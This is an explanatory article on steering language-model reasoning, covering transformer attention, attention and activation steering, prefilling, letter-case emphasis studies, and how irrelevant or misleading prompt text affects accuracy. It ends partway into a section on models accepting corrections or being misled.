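# Steering language model reasoning through attention and prompt-level interventions

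## How a language model's attention works and where it can be steered

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes the probability of each token in a fixed vocabulary coming next. A token is a whole word or a piece of one. Software then picks one token, appends it to the passage and runs the model again, so an answer comes out one token at a time. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this objective by its usual name, next-token prediction.

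Steering a model means changing what it writes without changing its parameters. The familiar way is to reword the prompt, the text a user supplies. Other methods intervene in the computation between the prompt and the next token, so understanding them requires a rough picture of that computation.

### From tokens to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the basic version of the original). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on every token position separately. The original had six layers in each of its two halves; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96.

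Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the vector at a token position is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added there. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes steering easier, because a vector added at a middle layer can still have an effect at the last one.

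Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it can't learn anything that depends on words further back.

### One attention head, step by step

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads running in parallel, eight of them in the original design. Each head multiplies the residual stream vector at every position by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors per token. The query of a token determines which earlier tokens will count for it. The key of a token determines how well it matches other tokens' queries. The value is the content that the head will carry over if the match is good. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Vaswani and colleagues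 write the whole operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector.

$QK^T$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, so a large entry means a good match. The head divides these products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to get the scores, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large (if the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$), and large inputs push the softmax into a region where training barely makes progress. In a model that generates text, the head also sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that no position can draw on the tokens after it. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 for each query. The head adds up the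 value vectors in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

In this example, an attention head operates at the position of "car" in the three tokens "the", "red", "car". We set $d_k = 4$, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and the query of "car" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The numbers are invented, and the value vectors have only two components to keep the example short.

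| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| red | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| car | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

The weights are $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The weighted sum of the values is about (6.7, 2.4), so most of what the head writes at "car" comes from "red". Without the division by 2, the weight on "red" would have been 0.87 instead of 0.67.

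Now suppose an experimenter adds 2 to the score of "the" before the softmax. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a constant $c$ to a score multiplies that token's term in the softmax by $e^c$, so here the term becomes about 7.4 times as large. The weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. "The" now has more than four times its former attention weight, but no information about it has reached "car", because the value vector of "the" is zero. The intervention only weakened the contribution of the other two tokens, so the output shrinks to (4.2, 1.6) and points in the same direction as before.

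Real value vectors won't be exactly zero, but the example illustrates that where a head moves information from is separable from what it moves, a distinction Elhage and colleagues treat as basic. An attention weight describes only where the information comes from. It also applies to a position, whose vector can hold information from other words. After several layers, the vector at "car" already contains information from "red", so a later head that attends to "car" may be picking up the color.

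### Four places to intervene

Suppose a prompt starts with the instruction "Answer in French", followed by ten pages of English and a question, and the model answers in English.

The obvious fix is to change the prompt. The user can repeat the instruction at the end or put it in capital letters. This requires access only to the text box.

An experimenter can also intervene in the attention computation, which is called attention steering. For example, they can leave the text as it is and add a constant to the scores of the tokens in "Answer in French", so that later tokens draw more heavily on them. Guardieiro and colleagues change the scores, while Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change the key vectors used to compute the scores.

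Another method, activation steering, changes the model's internal vectors directly. Guardieiro and colleagues call it latent steering. For example, an experimenter can run the model on many French and many English passages, average the residual stream vectors of each group, and subtract the English average from the French one. The result is a concept vector, a direction that is meant to represent "French". Adding it to the residual stream while the model writes should push the answer toward French even if the prompt never mentions the language. According to Li and colleagues, activation steering acts on broad attributes such as style, whereas attention steering can target particular tokens in a prompt.

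The last place to steer attention is the model's own writing. Many models produce a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models specifically to write a long one. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) describes how the system appends these thoughts to the user's prompt and generates the response from both. A sentence in the chain of thought is therefore more text for the model to attend to, and someone else can write it. In the French case, the experimenter could start the reasoning with "The user wants this in French, so" and let the model continue.

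Prefilling means writing the start of the model's output for it, and it also works on ordinary answers. In one example in its documentation, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks the model for its favorite color and prefills the reply up to the words "it would be green because". The model has to continue from there, and will presumably give reasons for green.

Which of these methods people can use depends on the model. Changing attention scores or internal vectors requires running the model on one's own machines, or at least having full access to its computations. Guardieiro and colleagues give this as their reason for using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model from 2024, and evidence about internal steering often comes from models of this kind. Prefilling needs only an interface that permits it. LiteLLM's documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*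 lists DeepSeek and Mistral among the providers that do. Anthropic has restricted prefilling in stages. Its 2025 documentation already excluded prefilling when the model reasons at length before answering, and according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models reject it altogether. Anthropic also now returns the reasoning in encrypted form. According to its *Preserved thinking*, a request to its newest models fails if the customer has edited the conversation before a block of reasoning, unless the customer agrees to drop the block. The stated purpose is to stop others from training their own models on Claude's reasoning, but the rule also keeps outside researchers from rewriting it. None of these restrictions apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

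### Attention in psychology

Psychologists used the word "attention" long before engineers did, and they don't fully agree on its meaning either. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, quotes both William James's "Everyone knows what attention is" and a recent article titled "No one knows what attention is", then describes the common core as "the flexible control of limited computational resources".

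People see sharply only at the center of gaze, so looking at one thing means seeing others less clearly. Attention involves a similar tradeoff even when the eyes stay still. When a cue tells subjects where to expect a faint striped pattern, they judge the pattern less accurately if it appears somewhere else.

Several things can direct a person's attention. Top-down attention, also commonly called endogenous attention (*Neither exogenous, nor endogenous*), follows a goal or an instruction. Salience comes from the stimulus. A single red shape among black ones draws the eye whatever the person is trying to do. The two can conflict. Lindsay describes subjects who were told to look at a particular target but looked at a salient distractor instead. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary negotiated by 21 researchers from competing camps, also lists selection history,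 the influence of what a person has attended to before. Goals can also backfire, as in the white bear effect, where trying not to think of something brings it to mind.

A transformer reweights its input flexibly and according to context. Its attention weights sum to 1, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. This makes attention a limited resource only in a weak sense, because every head in every layer has its own set of weights and no token has to go unprocessed. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, describe transformer attention as having lossless access to everything earlier in the text, unlike human memory. They built various memory limits into the attention mechanism and compared how well the resulting models predicted human reading times. Limits that depended on the content of the intervening words gave the best fit.

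Lindsay argues that self-attention, the kind used in transformers, resembles biological attention less than the older mechanisms it replaced, because it has no obvious top-down component. The older mechanisms selected from the input according to what was relevant to the output at that moment. In self-attention, words modify the encoding of other words in the same text. Lindsay suggests that the nearest psychological analogue may be priming, as when people recognize "doctor" faster after reading "hospital".

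That comparison dates from 2020 and concerns a translation model, and it probably undersells what a chat model does. When the instruction is itself part of the text, its content can flow into the vectors of later tokens and from there into their queries. A goal can then affect where the model attends, without any separate controller. There is some evidence of task-dependence in a neighboring kind of system. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two kinds of text-generating component attending over images, and the transformer's attention changed more between tasks, as human attention did. It also matched where people actually looked less well than the older design. (The two components differed in size as well, so the comparison is not clean.)

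Behavioral tests point to weak control, at least in somewhat older models. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes how Suketu Patel and colleagues gave models the Stroop task, which asks for the ink color of printed words that spell other colors. GPT-4o scored 91% on lists of five words, 57% on ten and 15% on forty, while people stay accurate on long lists. Patel and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and they take the collapse as a sign of fundamental limits compared with biological attention. The scores do show that the models failed to stick to the task, but that conclusion seems too strong, because accuracy alone can't show that the fault lies in the attention heads and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

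Gros notes that neuroscientists usually study how an attention signal modulates perception separately from what generates the signal. In a transformer, the two can't be separated this way because training shapes them together. An experimenter who adds a constant to the attention scores is in effect adding an external top-down signal that the rest of the network never trained with, so the network may not make good use of it.

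### What counts as an effect

An intervention can change a measurement inside the model, change the output, or improve the output. People easily confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is quite different.

Internal measurements are the easiest to make. One can add up the attention weights on the instruction (the attention mass), or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the model's internal vectors. But a probe may succeed by using information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, warns that later layers may ignore what the probe decodes, and that the probe may be detecting something correlated with the concept, such as word frequency. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example of the gap between decoding and use.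 Probes could read spatial information in two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in the image-understanding part of BAGEL, neither a single direction nor a group of them had an effect specific to spatial information. Researchers have also argued for years over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

A correlation between attention and behavior doesn't show that the attention caused the behavior. Suppose attention mass on "Answer in French" is higher in the runs where the model answers in French. The attention may have caused the French answers, or those prompts may have been shorter, which would both raise the attention mass and make the instruction easier to follow. Experimenters can routinely test this by keeping the model and the prompt fixed, changing only the attention scores, and checking whether French answers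 become more common. If they do, prompt length can't be the reason, because it stayed the same.

Researchers can still overclaim from an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the example of attention head 9.6 in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. If altering the head changes the answers, this supports the claim that the head matters under the tested conditions. It does not show that the head is the mechanism, since other paths may exist, or that the result will carry over to other prompts. Any intervention can also have side effects, and a large enough push in almost any direction will presumably disturb the output. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in a chess model, therefore treats evidence from a single type of intervention as weak and applies six types. In the French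 example, a sensible control would be to boost an irrelevant sentence by the same amount.

To judge whether steering has improved a model's output, we need a standard from outside the model, either that the answer is correct or that the model follows an instruction without getting worse in other ways. Guardieiro and colleagues predict from their theory, and report from their experiments with earlier methods, that boosting an instruction too strongly makes the model neglect details of the user's request. The model then follows the instruction, but its answer becomes less relevant. For example, a test that checks only whether a reply is in French would pass a French reply that answers the wrong question.

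## Writing the key words in capital letters

Typing part of a prompt in capital letters is about the easiest way to intervene, and it doesn't change the words. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects attention and answers in 13 models. Seven are ordinary language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, two are text-only reasoning models, and four also take images.

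### What they changed and what happened

The text models answered questions from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, while SQuADv2 requires an answer from a passage. Dillitzer and colleagues divided each prompt into a target (the correct answer according to the benchmark) and a context (everything else). They then changed the letter case of one or both, using 15 patterns in five families.

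The table shows one pattern from each family, applied to an invented sentence with "roots" as the target. It also lists the change in attention mass on the target and the average change in score across the three benchmarks, both in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B, the model studied most closely.

| Family | Example | Attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | PLANTS ABSORB WATER THROUGH THEIR ROOTS | +1.16 | +0.79 |
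| Target in capitals | plants absorb water through their ROOTS | +2.05 | +1.85 |
| Target in title case | plants absorb water through their Roots | about +0.4 | +0.21 |
| Target in alternating case | Plants absorb water through their rOoTs | +2.77 | −2.83 |
| Reversed emphasis | PLANTS ABSORB WATER THROUGH THEIR roots | about +0.3 | −1.30 |

Capitals improve the answers. Alternating case draws the most attention, somewhat more than capitals, but makes the answers worse. Reversed emphasis also lowers accuracy, even though attention mass on the target barely changes. In another reversed pattern, where the target is lowercase and the surrounding text alternates case, Qwen2.5-7B loses 2.8 points, about as much as when the target itself alternates, though attention on the target rises by only about 0.1. So on this model, the size of the attention shift doesn't predict whether accuracy will rise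 or fall.

LLaMA-3.1-8B has both the largest average gain, 8.95 points when the target is in capitals, and the largest average loss, 13.96 points when the target is in alternating case. Most of that loss comes from ARC, where its score drops from 73% to 42%.

Dillitzer and colleagues attribute the loss to competition for attention, with a strange-looking word drawing a large share of a head's weight away from the context. They cite one head in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B whose attention to the target word rises by 18.9 points when the word is in alternating case. This is possible, but so is a more mundane explanation. In LLaMA-3, "running" is one token, while "RuNnInG" is five (Ru, N, n, In, G), a sequence that presumably appeared rarely in training. The model may therefore represent the word's meaning less accurately, regardless of where its attention goes. Dillitzer and colleagues also find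 that the internal vectors drift further from normal under alternating case than under capitals, which fits either explanation.

Splitting also complicates the attention figures, because a word in five pieces can collect attention on each piece. Dillitzer and colleagues reply that two alternating patterns draw similar attention even though one lengthens the prompt by 4% and the other by 11%. This is weak evidence, because the difference in length comes from the context, and the target splits the same way in both. Their better evidence comes from a set of short sentences where changing the case left the tokenization stable. Attention still rose there, by 2.35 points for alternating case and 0.54 for capitals. They write that the token identities also stayed the same, but the model would then have received identical input, so they presumably mean the number of tokens. Some of the effect therefore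 seems to be a response to case itself, though perhaps a modest one for capitals.

### Better reading, or a hint?

The gains from capitals are weak evidence that emphasis helps a model use the relevant text, because the emphasized text is the answer. A multiple-choice question about which part of a plant absorbs water might offer "leaves", "petals", "ROOTS" and "stem". A person who knew nothing about plants could do well on such a test by picking the capitalized option.

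Dillitzer and colleagues chose this setup to avoid errors from a separate system guessing which words matter, and they describe the work as a study of a property of models, not as a method for improving scores. That is a fair reason to use the answer key when measuring attention, but it doesn't support their further conclusion that models have learned to treat capitals as a sign of importance and to use the extra attention productively. A model that picks the odd one out would produce the same scores.

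The results across benchmarks fit fairly well with the idea that capitals act as a hint. With the target in capitals and the rest in lowercase, the seven ordinary models gain between 2.5 and 15.3 points on MMLU-Pro, with LLaMA-3.1-8B rising from 29.59% to 44.39%. On SQuADv2, where a reader has to find the answer in running text, the same formatting changes the models' scores for word overlap with the correct answer by between zero and 2.1 points. If capitals helped models read, one would expect to see the benefit on SQuADv2. In the clearest case, Mistral-7B's attention mass on the answer nearly triples, from 0.012 to 0.032, but its score barely changes (43.52 before, 43.51 after). The comparison is imperfect because capitals also mark the answer in the SQuADv2 passage, and a model that replies in full sentences can find the right phrase and still score poorly on overlap.

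The samples are also small. ARC scores move in steps of 0.85 points, which implies about 117 questions, so Qwen2.5-7B's improvement from 88.03% to 88.89% amounts to one more correct answer. The double-digit gains of the LLaMA and Mistral models on MMLU-Pro are too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

The reversed-emphasis patterns were meant as the causal check. Dillitzer and colleagues report that drawing attention away from the answer systematically lowers accuracy, but their results are more mixed. Mistral-7B rises from 29.84% to 33.42% on MMLU-Pro when the answer is in lowercase and everything else is in alternating case. More importantly, these patterns can't rule out that the formatting hints at the answer. All three put the correct option in lowercase, and two also put the surrounding text in capitals or alternating case, so the correct option still looks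 different. The third leaves the surrounding text as it was, which changes nothing if the correct option was already in lowercase and can make it the odd one out if the options began with capitals. A better test would put one wrong option in capitals and leave everything else alone. If models then chose "PETALS" more often, the capitals would be acting as a hint, whereas if they kept choosing "roots", the reading account would be much more plausible.

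Another of their experiments shows that models can at least pick up such a hint. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 neutral sentences and asked which single word had received its primary focus. It named the designated word 12.6% of the time in normal text and 93.0% when that word was in capitals among lowercase words. Dillitzer and colleagues take this as a link between attention mass and what the model reports about itself. They may be right, but a model with no access to its own attention weights could also name the only capitalized word in a sentence. The result does show that capitals strongly affect the output when the model is asked which word it focused on.

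Results on code generation are another reason not to attribute every gain to attention. Qwen2.5-7B solves 11.9% of the programming problems in HumanEval at baseline and 17.0% when the target is in capitals and the context is unchanged. It also solves 17.0% when the whole prompt is in lowercase, although this barely changes attention on the target (+0.004 points).

People usually capitalize words in a prompt to stress an instruction, as in "Answer in FRENCH", rather than to give away an answer. The study didn't test this use. Its results make it likely that a model of this kind will register the emphasis, but it didn't measure whether the model obeys more often.

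### Models that reason, and models that see

In the two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, letter case seems to have almost no effect. Attention shifts by at most 0.23 points, and accuracy mostly stays within half a point of the baseline. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the thinking phase discards surface features such as case.

The thinking phase can't have dampened these attention shifts, because attention was measured while the model processed the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The shifts are small partly because there was so little attention to start with. On ARC, alternating case raises attention mass on the answer from 0.006 to 0.010 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is roughly the same proportion as the rise from 0.061 to 0.104 in Qwen2.5-7B.

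The accuracy figures are even harder to use. Without any change of case, the reasoning models score 3.74% and 0.33% on MMLU-Pro and 6.84% and 0.85% on ARC, well below random guessing. Most likely the test setup cut off their reasoning or failed to recognize their answers. Reasoning may well protect a model from the effects of typography, but this experiment can't show that because scores this low can hardly drop further.

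The pattern reverses in the models that take images. Here Dillitzer and colleagues changed only the text describing an object. Unusual case shifted attention from the image to the text by 12.4% on average, and the attention that remained on the image was more concentrated on the described object. The shift was slightly larger in the two reasoning models (14.9% and 12.9%) than in the two others (11.2% and 10.6%). The four models also differ in size and design, so comparing two against two gives only weak evidence for a claim about reasoning.

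### How people read capitals

Dillitzer and colleagues compare the effect to human vision, where uppercase letters stand out in lowercase text. A lone capitalized word plausibly does catch the eye, but the two studies they cite for letter case guiding human focus tested how well people recognize words in capitals, and people did slightly worse than with words in lowercase.

*The time course of the lowercase advantage in visual word recognition* (Vergara-Martínez, Perea and Leone-Fernandez, 2020) recorded students' brain activity while they decided whether single strings of letters were Spanish words. The students recognized lowercase words faster, and letter case affected an early brain response tied to visual features but not the later one tied to meaning. *Effects of Letter Case on Processing Sequences of Written Words* (Fournet, Mirault and colleagues, 2022) flashed five French words at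 people for a fifth of a second. When the words formed a sentence, people identified a given word 85.8% of the time in lowercase and 82.1% in capitals. Neither experiment put a capitalized word among lowercase ones, so neither measured whether a capitalized word stands out.

*Parafoveal and Foveal Processing of Abbreviations During Eye Fixations in Reading* (Slattery, Schotter and colleagues, 2011) found that in normal lowercase sentences, readers may be inclined to treat a capitalized string as an initialism before they look at it directly. *Capitalization interacts with syntactic complexity* (Cutter, Martin and Sturt, 2020) describes evidence that readers process an upcoming noun more if it is capitalized. People also tend to remember emphasized passages better. These human effects can be compared with those in language models, but they involve memory and cues about what kind of word is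 coming as much as visual pull.

People also show a gap between attention and performance. Perea, Rosa and Marcet (2017), in *Where is the locus of the lowercase advantage during sentence reading?*, tracked readers' eyes and found that they read all-capital sentences more slowly and looked longer at the words, which took more work to read. In later experiments, Fournet, Mirault and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of alternating letter case on processing sequences of written words*, asked people whether word sequences were grammatical. Responses were slower for sEnTeNcEs lIkE tHiS than for sentences where WHOLE words ALTERNATED, though error rates didn't differ significantly between the two conditions in the first experiment. People can slow down and still understand, but the language models in the letter-case study answered at once, so they couldn't take extra time.

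The comparison with human readers fails because a person and a text model receive different input. A person sees letter shapes, and capitals differ from their neighbors in size and outline. A text model receives token numbers, which are different for "ROOTS" and "roots" but contain no visual information. Any special effect of capitals must come from the training text, where people put warnings and headings in capitals, so it is more like knowing a convention than noticing a red shape among black ones.

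### Do attention weights explain anything?

Well before this, researchers had argued about what attention weights show. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to the habit of presenting the most heavily weighted words as the reason for a model's prediction. They found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based importance, which estimates how much the output would respond to a small change in each word. For the same text, they could also often find different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged.

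*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces one of their examples. A model reads that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden. Moving its attention to John's destination, which is irrelevant to the question, leaves the output almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because both destinations are the word "garden", so the value vectors are probably similar and the head carries much the same information from either place. In 2019 experiments summarized in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith instead set the highest attention weight to zero. The prediction often stayed the same, although the most heavily weighted words generally mattered more than the least weighted.

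Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation. If several sets of attention weights lead to the same prediction, the model's actual weights can still be one of several possible accounts of how it got there. They also objected to treating the weights as separable from the rest of the model. The network learns them together, so a fair test must use alternative weights that a trained model could have ended up with. In some cases they managed to train models that did. But when they transferred the frozen weights to a simpler model, the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones, which suggests that the originals had captured something about the task. On some datasets, however, even weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could hardly explain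 the predictions of a model that didn't need it.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides were mostly discussing small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A transformer, by contrast, has hundreds of heads feeding into one another. The question is still open, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either position. In practice, people often treat attention as a partial explanation and check it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, removes the most-attended sentences from a legal case to see whether the predictions change.

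The letter-case results extend Jain and Wallace's doubts to larger transformers. Jain and Wallace showed that attention can change while the prediction stays the same. The letter-case results go further, because two changes both move attention toward the correct answer, but one raises accuracy and the other lowers it. Someone who judged prompts by the attention mass on the correct answer would have preferred alternating case, which was the worst choice for most of these models.

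But this doesn't show that attention is irrelevant to the answers, because changing "roots" to "rOoTs" alters the information the heads move as well as which tokens they attend to. Changing the attention weights directly, while keeping the text the same, would separate the two effects.

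## Distracting, misleading and corrective text in the prompt

Adding a sentence to a prompt, unlike capitalizing words already there, gives the model something new to reason about. The sentence may be irrelevant, wrong or a correction. A small math problem, adapted from one of the experiments below, illustrates all three. Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, so how many apples do they have together? The answer is 12. If the prompt also mentions that Liz has 4 peaches, a distracted model might add them and answer 16. A user might mislead the model by suggesting that the answer is 16. If the model has already answered 16, someone might correct it by saying the answer is 12.

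### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question in each of 100 grade-school math problems, varying the sentence's topic, names and numbers. The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, and they tested models on a sample of 4,000.

The main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, and the prompt included one worked example with step-by-step reasoning. The model solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. It got every tested version right for only 6 of the 100 problems, though that is a demanding standard with about 40 versions per problem. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was about something else (80.7%).

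Part of the drop may come from their choice of problems, all of which at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. The same model and prompt solved only about 60% of a wider set, so some of the original successes were probably lucky, and almost any change of wording could have undone them. But luck can't explain why on-topic sentences lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones.

Irrelevant text in a prompt can cause errors even when its numbers don't enter the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. A year of soap costs $48. With one prompting method, the model took the ten months as the life of the soap. With another, it had Maria buying a bar every month, for $96, an error that doesn't use the number ten. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant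 Context?*, later built a more controlled version of the test and found that irrelevant text affects both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 was correct for 99.7% of the problems. So the model could solve nearly every problem, but the extra sentence made it less reliable.

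### Do reasoning models still get distracted?

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models from 2025 handle GSM-IC well, even when they reason at length. The researchers had to use stranger distractions to find failures. A typical prompt tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always 2.

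Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned for longer. Its written reasoning sometimes reached the simple answer and then returned to the probabilities, apparently to use everything in the prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell most, from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest responses with five distractors.

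Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. R1's longer responses were less accurate, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. When the researchers varied the requested amount of reasoning instead, R1 showed no such decline. Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both setups, so the extra reasoning probably did it some harm.

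*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo et al., 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets with three kinds of distractor: an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history, and a "hard negative", which is text that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On competition math, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7% to between 81% and 83%, depending on the distractor. On a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, it fell from 70.2% to 35.2% with hard negatives. Hard negatives may be closer to misinformation than to noise, because Lee and colleagues describe removing distractors that help answer the question, but not those that suggest a plausible wrong answer.

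Two of the paper's headline claims are stronger than its data. The reported drop of up to 80% is in the harmonic mean of a small model's 11 scores. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest value, and one score had fallen from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same scores falls by about 45%. The paper also claims that random text is enough to make models misaligned, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias. According to the results table, that drop came from hard negatives. The score was 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chats.

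Resisting distraction also takes more computation. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when math problems contained distractors, while standard models lost up to 41, but the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. The models in all of these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Lee and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended much more to the distractor in problems it answered incorrectly than in those it answered correctly. They conclude that future methods should suppress this attention. That might work, but a model that has started calculating with the distractor will attend to it while writing the calculation, so the attention could be a result of the mistake.

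### Rewriting the prompt before answering

An instruction to ignore the peaches leaves the peaches in the prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, remove them instead, by running the model twice:

1. The model receives the whole prompt, along with an instruction to extract the useful or unbiased parts and write them out under two labels, one for the context and one for the question.
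2. The model receives only this rewritten prompt and answers it.

Normally a model answers a prompt $x$ directly, as $y \sim \text{LLM}(x)$. Here it first writes $x' \sim \text{LLM}(P(x))$, where $P$ wraps the prompt in the extraction instruction, and then answers $y \sim \text{LLM}(x')$.

Suppose Elsa's problem includes the peaches and a remark from the user, "I think the answer is 16, but I'm really not sure." A good rewrite keeps only the question and, as context, the facts about Elsa's and Anna's apples. In the second run, the model can't add the peaches or defer to the user's guess, because its input contains neither.

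Weston and Sukhbaatar tested this with LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. On 200 trivia prompts in which the user offered an opinion about the answer, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model reached without the opinions. On GSM-IC with on-topic distractors, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%.

Deleting the text seems to matter. When Weston and Sukhbaatar gave the model both the rewrite and the original prompt, trivia accuracy was only 74.5%. When they skipped the rewrite and just asked for an unbiased answer, accuracy was 71.7%, and a wrong suggestion from the user still lowered it to 38%. They infer that attention has to be all-or-nothing to keep out misleading text. This may help explain why reasoning models still get distracted. A model can write in its chain of thought that the peaches are irrelevant, but the peaches stay in the prompt, just as the original did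 when the model was given both versions.

The third test is harder to interpret. A model commented on an argument that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written, and GPT-4 rated how positive or negative the comments were. A perfectly neutral response scored 5 for objectivity. The rewriting method scored 3.82, the ordinary prompt 2.23, and a prompt without the user's remark 3.0. But this scale rewards neutrality, so an accurate and harsh review of a bad argument would score poorly. The rewriting method's second run also included a request for an unbiased answer, which the ordinary prompt lacked, so some of the gain could come from that request.

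The name comes from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which calls fast, automatic judgment System 1 and slow, effortful judgment System 2. Weston and Sukhbaatar compare a transformer's attention to System 1 and their rewriting step to System 2, which takes over when a task needs deliberate attention. The comparison describes the method's purpose fairly well, but not its mechanism. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) warns that the term "attention" can mislead, because the method edits text and does not modify the attention computation inside the model. The same network, with the same attention heads, also does both steps, so there is no second system. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Kahneman's earlier account of attention as a limited supply of effort does not carry over to transformers.

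The first run reads the original prompt, so a distraction can still affect what the model keeps. Later experiments with related methods suggest that this is a serious problem. Lee and colleagues tried three techniques in which a language model reorganizes or refines the material in a prompt, and none clearly improved robustness. They removed only part of the noise and sometimes removed information the task required. Lee and colleagues got better results by training models with a reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked passage of their reasoning, which resembles the extraction step of System 2 Attention. With hard negatives, this training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 24.6 to 33.4.

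Deleting everything that looks like a hint can also make answers worse. When users suggested the correct answer in the trivia test, the ordinary prompt did better than one with no suggestion, and rewriting lost that benefit. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example of a seemingly useless sentence that helps. Asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, Llama-3.1-8B favored words like "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, it favored "Spanish". A filter that keeps only facts about Argentina would remove the sentence that made the question clear.

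### Corrections and false corrections

A model needs to accept a correction when its answer is wrong and resist attempts to change its answer when it is right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measures both with the same procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, sees short messages from six simulated people, such as "I go with (B)", and then answers again with its first answer still in the conversation. The people all give the correct answer, all give the same wrong answer, or split.

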